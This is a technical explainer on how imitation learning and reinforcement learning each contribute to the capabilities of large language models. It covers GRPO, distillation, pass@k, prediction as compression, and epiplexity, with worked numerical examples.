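# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning as sources of capability in large models

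## The two ways of learning and how they are used in large models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers, and developers do it in two ways. In imitation learning, training adjusts the parameters so that the model reproduces text and actions that somebody else produced. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Current models go through both, usually in that order. It is much less clear how much of their ability comes from each, which matters for whether a model that learned from human text can become better than the humans who wrote it.

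### Tokens, policies and the usual order of training

The small pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

This procedure fits the vocabulary of RL without much forcing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as a policy, meaning the rule by which a learner chooses its next action. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. The state is "The color of the sky", the action is "is", and the new state is "The color of the sky is". One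 complete attempt, from the prompt to the final token, is a rollout. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $\theta$ the parameters, then the probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

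Developers usually train large models in four stages. Pretraining, the first and broadest, is next-token prediction on a very large body of web pages, books and code. Mid-training continues the same kind of prediction on selected data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also next-token prediction, but on chosen demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants. The last stage is RL. The first three stages are all imitation, and until recently they took nearly all the computing power. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) dates the change to 2024, when companies began to spend a growing share of their training budgets on the stages after pretraining, many of which use RL.

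Mid-training is the newest of the four and the least settled. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe a recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA. Their smaller model went through up to 500 billion tokens of mid-training and then 100 billion tokens of SFT. They added mid-training because pretraining text contains almost no record of models working as agents, which means running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Pretraining also usually cuts text into stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a software project can run to hundreds of thousands.

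This order is customary but not required. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced its model R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, with no SFT in between. The stages can also overlap. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the pretrained Qwen2.5 models, which many groups had used to reproduce R1-Zero, answered questions every time without special formatting, whereas a pure text predictor would often continue the question. They suspect that the pretraining data already contained question-and-answer pairs. If so, some experiments on "RL without demonstrations" used models that had already learned from demonstrations during pretraining.

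### Learning by imitation

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom they call collectively the expert. In the basic case the expert's data consist of pairs: a state, and the action the expert took in it. Behavioural cloning is the simplest method that uses such pairs. It treats the expert's action as the correct answer to a classification problem and trains the model to predict it. For a language model, with a demonstration $y$ in reply to a prompt $x$, the loss to be minimised is

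$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, which add up to a loss of 2.30. The third token affects the parameter update most because the model gave it the lowest probability. During this calculation the model is given the demonstrator's previous tokens, even where it would have written different ones. In use it continues from its own text, so small departures from the demonstrator's behavior can accumulate.

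Pretraining minimises exactly this sum, with a document in place of the demonstration and no separate prompt. The same sum also measures how well the model could compress the document. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) describe most language-model training as imitation learning, and behavioural cloning as the equivalent of next-token prediction in sequential decision problems. The two objectives are mathematically identical, but the likeness between documents and demonstrations is looser than this suggests.

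A web page demonstrates how to write a web page, but usually not how to do the task we want the model to do. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish demonstrations, which show states together with the expert's actions, from mere observations, which show how the situation changed but not what the expert did to change it. A published proof is closer to an observation. Its tokens are all there, but it omits the failed attempts, sketches and week of thinking that went into the mathematician's work. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats human-written web text as a compressed record of the thinking behind it, and proposes writing the missing thoughts back into the training data.

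The writer also knew things that the text omits. A reporter who describes a football match has watched it and knows the score. A model predicting the score from the report's opening paragraph doesn't have that knowledge, so it cannot copy how the reporter chose the next word. The best it can do is spread its probability over plausible scores. This is reasonable for a predictor to learn, but it is strange to call it imitation when the reporter was certain of the score.

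There is a further gap in records of agents, which alternate between commands, which are the agent's actions, and replies from the computer, which are nobody's actions. Pretraining normally trains on every token alike. In mid-training, Singhal and colleagues leave the computer's replies out of the loss, and report that including them made the model worse after SFT. So it can matter in practice which tokens are treated as behaviour to copy.

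### Learning from reward

In RL, the training data start as prompts without answers. The model generates a response $y$, called a rollout, which receives a reward $R(y)$. The goal is to raise the expected reward, which is the average over the model's own attempts. Often the only reward comes when the response is complete; in Sun's formulation, every earlier step has a reward of zero.

A reward can come from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program's tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A reward can also come from a second model trained to predict human judgements. Such a model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based check does not have this weakness, and they drop the penalty.

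To raise the expected reward, one needs to know how it changes with the parameters. The expectation is a sum over all possible responses, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(y)$. Differentiating it, and using the fact that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, gives the policy-gradient formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

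The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response $y$ more likely. The reward sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt. Subtracting it makes individual updates much less noisy but leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the extra terms cancel. The difference $R(y) - b$ is the attempt's advantage.

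Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from DeepSeek's work on mathematics, samples several attempts at the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods, since an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others at the same problem. For example, if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, the mean reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. Training makes every token of the two successful attempts more likely and every token of the six failures somewhat less likely.

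If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, all eight advantages are 0, and the parameters do not change. They also do not change when all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 5%, about two in three groups of eight give no signal. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with public success rates for one mid-sized model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems gave no signal, and at 64, 17% still gave none. They describe 11.2% as giving no signal at any group size, since the model had solved those problems either always or never. That claim is a little too strong, because a problem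 that the model solves once in a thousand tries will usually show zero successes in 64. RL can still learn from such a problem, but it needs many attempts.

The advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 above come from a simplified version of GRPO. The version DeepSeek first published also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. Dr. GRPO also omits the original's division by response length, which penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. Neither change affects the unanimous groups, where every advantage is zero.

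### The two updates side by side

Because $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, the two updates have nearly the same form. The direction in which imitation moves the parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

and the direction in which RL moves them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[(R(y) - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

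One difference is the source of the text over which the expectation is taken. Learning is on-policy when the text comes from the model's current policy and off-policy when it comes from any other source, including an older version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues base their whole survey on this distinction because it determines which situations the model practices in. Off-policy text can expose a model to things it would hardly ever have written, while on-policy text exposes it to the mistakes it actually makes.

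Imitation learning also gives a more detailed training signal than plain RL, because each token of a demonstration is a separate target. Plain RL assigns a single number to the whole attempt and applies it equally to every token. If a correct solution goes off track for a page and then recovers, training reinforces that page too, and only comparison across many attempts shows which parts helped.

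RL uses failures by giving them a negative advantage. Behavioural cloning cannot use them because it gives everything in the dataset a weight of one, so a developer who thinks a document is bad can only leave it out.

The most important difference is what each update maximises. Sun shows that the imitation loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution over responses equals the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, a perfect imitator will also be right 70% of the time and will make the same mistakes in the rest. A perfect reward maximiser would pass the check every time, and would be right every time if the check were accurate. Its reward also doesn't depend on writing like the demonstrator, or like any person. Real training stops well short of either optimum.

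### Methods that mix the two

Many common methods combine an element of imitation learning with one of reinforcement learning (RL). Rejection fine-tuning, for example, is behavioural cloning on the model's own successful attempts. The policy gradient reduces to this when the baseline $b$ is zero and the reward is 1 or 0, because failures then drop out and successes get a weight of one. Rejection fine-tuning is a plain form of RL if the developer draws fresh attempts for every update, but training becomes increasingly off-policy as the model changes if they all come from one large batch drawn at the start.

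Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, adds a second complication, because a teacher network can supply the probability it gives each option as well as its choice. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a car at a junction, an imitator learns that the expert turned right, whereas a distilled student can learn that the teacher gave right 80% and left 20%. In language models, "distillation" covers learning from either the choices or the probabilities. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) contrasts the usual form with on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it. The usual loss penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher writes, while the on-policy loss penalises it for writing what the teacher would not.

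Preference optimisation and RL from human feedback both start from comparisons of two responses. Preference optimisation trains directly on these comparisons. RL from human feedback first trains a reward model to predict which response people would choose, then uses that model's scores as the reward for RL.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the signal is | Do failures count? | Where it belongs |
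|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model, now or earlier | Every token of the attempts that passed a check | No | Imitation loss on RL-style data |
| Distillation | A teacher model | The teacher's tokens, or its probabilities at each token | No | Imitation, off-policy |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probabilities at each token | Yes, where the teacher finds the text unlikely | On-policy data, imitation target |
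| Preference optimisation | Usually a fixed set of sampled pairs | Which of two responses a judge preferred | Yes, as the rejected response | Off-policy, learns from comparisons |
| RL from human feedback | The model itself | A learned score for the whole response | Yes | RL with a learned reward |

To trace where a capability came from, it seems better to classify training methods by where the text and the judgement of it came from than by the loss alone. Rejection fine-tuning has the same kind of loss as pretraining, but its text comes from trial and error and is kept only if it passes a check.

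### Counting attempts

To test whether training gave a model a new ability or only made it more reliable, researchers usually let it attempt each problem more than once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. For a single problem, if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this probability is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

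If model A solves each of two problems half the time, and model B always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per problem, model A's pass@k rises to 99.6%, while model B's stays at 50%. Model A can produce both solutions but does so unreliably, which is also the condition under which a GRPO group contains something to learn from. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 on pretrained models as an indicator of whether RL has correct solutions to reinforce. If RL turned model A into model B, its pass@1 would not change, but the number of problems it could solve would halve. Researchers disagree about how often real RL runs make a model more reliable on some problems while reducing the range it can solve, and about whether pass@k is a fair way to measure this.

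### What a "source of capability" could be

People who say that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, or that most of it now comes from RL, may be making any of several claims. One is that the stage used most of the computing power. A company can easily state this for its own models, but the amount of computing power a stage used doesn't show what the stage achieved.

The two methods also differ in how much information they supply. A demonstration of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand targets. A pass-or-fail check on an attempt of the same length supplies at most one bit, and on average less than a third of a bit if the model solves the problem 5% of the time. By this count, imitation supplies far more information. But the count treats all bits as equal, even though most of the information in a demonstration concerns spelling, phrasing and incidental facts, while the check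 shows whether the attempt succeeded.

The most informative meaning of "source" is probably counterfactual: a stage is the source of whatever capability is lost when it is removed and everything else stays the same. Singhal and colleagues tested mid-training this way. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, their smaller model scored 60.7% in single attempts after SFT alone and 64.5% when 500 billion tokens of mid-training came first. Pass@3 also rose, from 72.2% to 75.0%, so the gain was not only in reliability. In an earlier run with 100 billion tokens, they also tested removing the records of agents at work, which the recipe keeps to 10–15% of the mixture. The scores were 59.7% with no mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training but without those records, and 63.5% with everything. Most of the gain depended on a small share of the tokens, so even within a single stage, effect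 was not proportional to token count. Some of those records came from earlier teacher models. If RL had shaped the teachers, which is likely for agents of this kind, its products entered the new model through an imitation loss.

Measuring a stage's contribution by removing it is also difficult, because the stages depend on one another. Without pretraining, there would be almost no successful attempts for RL to reward. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, review evidence that Llama models respond poorly to RL compared with Qwen models, but reach similar results after mid-training on structured reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) interprets such findings as a division of labour, in which mid-training supplies missing elementary skills and RL combines and amplifies them. If this is right, much of the gain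 from RL disappears when either stage is removed. Testing each removal separately then counts that gain twice, so the stages' estimated contributions add up to more than the total gain.

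## What it means to call pretraining compression

Any program that assigns probabilities to the next token can also compress files, and the lower its loss, the smaller the compressed files. This is a theorem, and pretraining is compression in that exact sense. Some people conclude that a pretrained model can only store and replay what people wrote, while others conclude that compressing human text well enough requires a model of the world that produced the text.

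### From probabilities to bits

Arithmetic coding, an algorithm from the 1970s, links prediction to compression by turning a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually comes next, divides that share in the same way for the following token, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the entire text.

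Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Let the first token's share be the interval from 0 to 1/2. If the second token's share is the second quarter of that, the interval narrows to between 1/8 and 1/4. If the third token's share is the last eighth of what remains, the final interval runs from 15/64 to 16/64. Every number that begins 0.001111 in binary lies inside it, so the compressed text is the six bits 001111. To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model, finds the token whose share contains the number, writes down that token and repeats within that share.

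The width of the final interval is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and picking out an interval of width $w$ takes $-\log_2 w$ bits. A token with probability $p$ therefore takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The three tokens take 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in all. Without a model, if each of 50,000 tokens were equally likely, each would take about 15.6 bits and the three together about 47. Intervals rarely line up with binary fractions as neatly as they do here, but the misalignment adds at most two bits to the whole text, however long it is.

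The total, $-\sum_t \log_2 \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, is the pretraining loss with logarithms in base 2. The three-token demonstration in the previous section, which had a loss of 2.30, would take 3.3 bits. Averaged over texts from a source with distribution $q$, the length splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[-\log_2 \pi_\theta(x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

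The entropy $H(q)$ is the number of bits that even a perfect model of the source would need. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits the model needs because its probabilities are wrong. Training can lower only this term, which reaches zero when the model's distribution equals the source's.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If appending a symbol to a file makes the compressed version only slightly longer, the compressor in effect treats that symbol as likely, and the increase in length gives its probability. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the ordinary compression program gzip as a generative model in this way to continue half-finished pictures, though the results were mostly noise.

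### Chinchilla as a file compressor

Delétang and colleagues also applied the main conversion to Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion parameters that was then a year old. They compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The figures below give the compressed size as a percentage of the original size.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's own size |
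|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Network of 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC, although it was trained on text. It saw only 2,048 bytes at a time, while PNG and FLAC had the whole file. (The paper's abstract gives still lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Its parameters stay fixed during compression, so Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the regularities of a picture from its first few hundred bytes and uses them to predict the rest. The small network trained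 on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images, so not every text predictor has this ability. Chinchilla had far more parameters and far more varied training text, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The last column counts the model as part of the compressed file, since the receiver needs it too. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed version of a one-gigabyte file is more than 140 times as large as the original. Chinchilla would save space overall only on terabytes of data. With smaller networks, Delétang and colleagues found a best size for each dataset, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

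Prequential coding is another way to measure compressed size, and it fits pretraining better. The sender and receiver start from the same untrained network. The sender encodes a piece of data using the network's current predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it identically. The sender never needs to send the parameters, because the receiver's training produces the same ones. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training, plus the length of a short training program. For a model that sees each document once, the area under the loss curve is therefore the compressed size of its training corpus.

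### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew the strongest conclusion from this equivalence. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a model has to capture what causes the statistics of text in order to compress them. People's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so in his view a model that predicts their words well enough must have captured something about those thoughts. He also disputed the claim that next-token prediction can only match people. If asked what a person of exceptional insight would do, he argued, a good enough predictor might extrapolate the answer from how ordinary people behave, even if no such person exists.

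Sutskever gave a more formal version in a talk at the Simons Institute, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises. If a good compressor receives two datasets together, it can describe the patterns they share once instead of twice. Learning from a huge unlabelled dataset should then help with a smaller task that shares some of its structure. The ideal compressor would reach the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. He regards large neural networks trained by gradient descent as approximations to this ideal. His example was iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that learned features useful for classifying images by learning to predict the next pixel.

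A book chapter published by Manning describes an earlier, clearer example of this mechanism. In 2017, OpenAI researchers, including Sutskever, trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found that a single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, even though nobody had labelled the reviews. Whether a reviewer likes a product affects which words come next, so tracking it lets the network encode the reviews in fewer bits.

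These examples support the claim that compression can produce understanding of a kind, but the argument is about ideal compression, and real models fall some way short of that. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes another of Sutskever's illustrations, a detective novel whose last pages name the murderer. To predict the name, a model must have solved the crime. But solving it saves very few bits. With eight equally likely suspects, the name takes 3 bits to encode. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the model needs about 3 bits for each, solving the crime saves 0.001% of the total, so a model can have an excellent loss and still be unable to solve it. Models will tend to learn grammar, style and common facts first, because these save bits on every page, and may never learn rarer and more difficult skills.

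Sutskever sounded more cautious in November 2025, when he spoke to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He still described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he added that the data is finite, that current models generalise far worse than people, and that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data.

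### Who did the exploring

It matters that the projection is of the world, but it matters just as much that people made it. Suppose a chemistry handbook lists the melting points of a thousand compounds. Somebody had to choose the compounds, make them, heat them and write down the temperatures. A model trained on the handbook gets the results without doing any of that work. If melting points follow some regularity, a model that captures it will compress the table better, and may then correctly predict the melting point of a compound that isn't listed. But if an unmeasured compound breaks the regularity, someone has to heat it to find its melting point, however well the model compresses the table.

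People who call pretraining compression mean that the model compresses data someone else generated. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, draw a more general distinction between optimisation, which fits a model to data, and exploration, which obtains the data. They argue that AI research had put nearly all its effort into optimisation. A model trained on a fixed dataset does no exploration, even if the training items are cleverly chosen or ordered, because choosing and ordering them cannot supply anything the dataset lacks.

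Jiang and colleagues reject the idea that imitation compresses while reinforcement learning explores. An RL agent explores only inside a simulator that somebody built, and the simulator limits its experience much as a dataset would. They were writing when most RL took place in games and simulations. For a language model, the counterpart of the simulator is a collection of problems with automatic checks. The model produces its own attempts, but people still decide which problems are worth attempting. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that from what he hears, all the companies have teams that do nothing but build new RL environments. He contrasted this with pretraining, where developers wanted all the data and did not have to think hard about what to include. That overstates the difference, because developers also choose the mixture of pretraining text, which Finzi and colleagues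 say takes extensive trial and error.

Letting a model gather its own data carries a danger as well. Jiang and colleagues imagine an assistant that shops online and finds good deals on Amazon. It therefore visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages, gets better at using them, and eventually never looks anywhere else. In their notation, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a data distribution $D(\theta)$, and learning stops at any point $\theta^*$ where

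$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[L(Z, \theta)\big]$$

A model can reach a point where it is already the best fit to the data it causes to exist. One remedy is to deliberately search for data on which the model does badly but could improve.

### Whether a compressor can exceed its source

The formula for average code length implies that the best possible predictor of human text, like the perfect imitator in the previous section, writes as people do, mistakes included. This is correct as a statement about distributions, and it seems to settle what pretraining can achieve.

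A predictor may have skills that did not go into the text, because predicting a text is a different task from writing it and may need skills that the writer never used. The detective novelist chose the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, so the novelist never had to solve the crime, but a model that predicts the name does. Similarly, the football reporter in the previous section already knew the score, while a model has to predict it. A second reason is that the text comes from a whole population rather than a single writer. A later section covers experiments on imitators that beat their teachers.

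Finzi and colleagues built a theory around this gap. They start from what they call three paradoxes, which are statements that classical information theory supports but practice seems to contradict.

*Deterministic computation cannot create information.* Running data through a fixed program never increases its Shannon entropy and increases its Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the program. Yet AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm, and ended up with megabytes of parameters that encode how to play well.

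In information theory, $X$ followed by $Y$ contains the same information as $Y$ followed by $X$. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left. Similarly, the product of two large primes is easy to predict from the primes, but the primes are very hard to predict from the product. According to a forum question titled *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at Sutskever's talk raised a related objection that the order of the data matters when training a network but not in Kolmogorov complexity.

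The inference at issue is that training on likelihood can only match the process that generated the data. That process is a perfect model of its own output, so there would seem to be nothing to learn beyond it.

All three statements assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The outcome of a long calculation gives such an observer no new information, because the program and its input already determine it. A real learner can't run the calculation, so the outcome can give it a lot of new information.

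### Epiplexity

To measure this, Finzi and colleagues define a quantity they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Fix a limit $T$ on computation. Among all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within that limit, take the one with the smallest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the expected length of the data once the program has compressed it. Adding the size of the model to the size of the compressed file is also what made Chinchilla's score so poor. The first term gives the epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, which represents the structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The second gives the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, which represents what still looks random to that learner.

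A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program ("every bit is fifty-fifty") predicts it as well as any other, and the rest of its description length is entropy. A string that repeats 01 forever has little epiplexity and little entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a long string of $n$ bits, whose Shannon entropy is only $k$. But no efficient program can distinguish the string from true randomness, so for a learner with limited time the entropy is close to $n$. The generator's computation has created a lot of apparent randomness and practically no structure.

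The proven results about structure are weaker. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues show that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guarantees only a tiny amount, and the proof does not produce an example. Their claim that ordinary text holds a great deal of structure depends on estimates.

The simplest estimate of how much structure a network has learned uses the loss curve. Suppose a network trains on a million fresh tokens with an average loss of 4 bits per token, and the finished network would need only 3 bits per token for the same text. Prequential coding sends the data in 4 million bits. Three million of these encode what the finished network still cannot predict, and the remaining million count as structure that has passed from the data into the parameters. This million is the area between the loss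 curve and its final level. Noise gives no area because the loss never falls, and a trivial pattern gives little because the loss falls at once, so a large area requires the loss to fall steadily over a long period of training.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is heuristic. They also use a stricter method, which trains a student network on samples from a teacher and counts the divergence between the two at each step. This method takes two to ten times as long, and its figures are usually several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

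### Learners that extract more than the generator contains

The clearest demonstrations use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells looks like after 48 updates. The models learned the pattern almost immediately under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly for as long as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three generating programs are equally short, so we can't tell from a program's length how much there is to learn from its output.

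A second set of experiments imitates the detective novel. The generating program picks a table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, shows the model part of the table, and writes 512 symbols according to the full table. The model can look up the visible probabilities but has to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The models learned to look up probabilities before they learned to estimate them, and their final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was. The generating program does not estimate probabilities, so the models had learned a procedure that the source of their data did not have.

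In a harder version, the models had to predict four updates of rule 30 on 32 cells without seeing some of the starting cells. They still reached the best possible loss, but each additional hidden cell multiplied the computation they needed. This would be expected if the models were trying every possible starting row and discarding those that didn't fit.

These results refute the claim that a predictor can learn only what the generator contains, but they don't show a predictor outperforming the generator at the generator's own task. With the hidden table, the generator has the true probabilities, and the model can only estimate them. The model gains a different skill, inference from evidence. This could still matter a great deal for human text. A doctor who writes up a case after the tests come back already knows the diagnosis, while a model that learns to predict it from the opening paragraph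 is training on a task closer to diagnosis.

Finzi and colleagues also study emergence, where simple rules produce patterns that are easier to describe directly than in terms of the rules. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the rules concern single cells, but someone who wants to predict the board many steps ahead without simulating it benefits from knowing about "gliders", small shapes that travel across it. To test this, they returned to rule 54 and compared a network that predicts the final row directly with one that can write out the intermediate rows. On small compute budgets the direct network did better, and its epiplexity grew with computation, probably because it was learning more kinds of moving pattern and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget the step-by-step network abruptly became the better of the two, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, because it had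 enough computation to apply the short rule repeatedly and no longer needed the shortcuts.

So the extra structure replaces computation that the learner doesn't have the resources to do. Finzi and colleagues expect natural data will rarely show such a drop, since nobody can simulate the physics and psychology behind a web page.

Structure learned in this way may or may not be useful elsewhere. One encouraging experiment used chess games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on this harder format did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In another comparison, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games less, and small images the least. Over 99% of the information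 in the images was random to the model. Text's high epiplexity may help explain why pretraining on it transfers so widely.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the link more directly. They trained separate small models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average score on seven standard tests, which is suggestive at best with only five points. They then built a method that chooses training data for its expected epiplexity. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on data chosen this way averaged 43.3% on ten tests, against 42.8% with the best earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection.

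### Training on text that models wrote

If computation can create learnable structure, then a model might usefully train on text written by models, even though classical information theory says that such text adds nothing. But repeated training on model output can also make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. Some simple mathematics shows why the danger is real. When a model imitates its own unselected samples, the average update is

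$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

A model trained on its own output has nothing to learn on average, because it already fits that output perfectly. Jiang and colleagues describe this standstill. But any actual sample differs from the average by chance, and the errors add up. If a phrase appears in one document in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 documents won't contain it. A model that closely fits a sample without the phrase will produce it less often, so the phrase is even less likely to appear in the next model's training data. Adding fresh human text would bring the phrase back.

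The process has to do more than copy to produce any gain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, although many are connected, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They searched a pretraining corpus for pairs of similar documents and trained a model to write one member of a pair given the other. They then ran this model over the corpus to produce many new documents, and pretrained on the old and new text together. They used no stronger teacher model, so the gain could not come from a teacher's additional knowledge.

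Yang and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to a trillion tokens. The baseline repeated the same real text 20 times, using the same amount of computation. Training on the synthetic documents consistently beat repetition, by 0.14 to 3.74 percentage points depending on the benchmark, and closed a significant part of the gap to a model with 20 times as much unique real text. Yang and colleagues interpreted the new documents as more than paraphrases. The model seemed to pick out the central idea of a document and write something new around it. The relations between documents were already in the corpus, but the usual loss did not push the model to learn them, and writing them out as text made them learnable.

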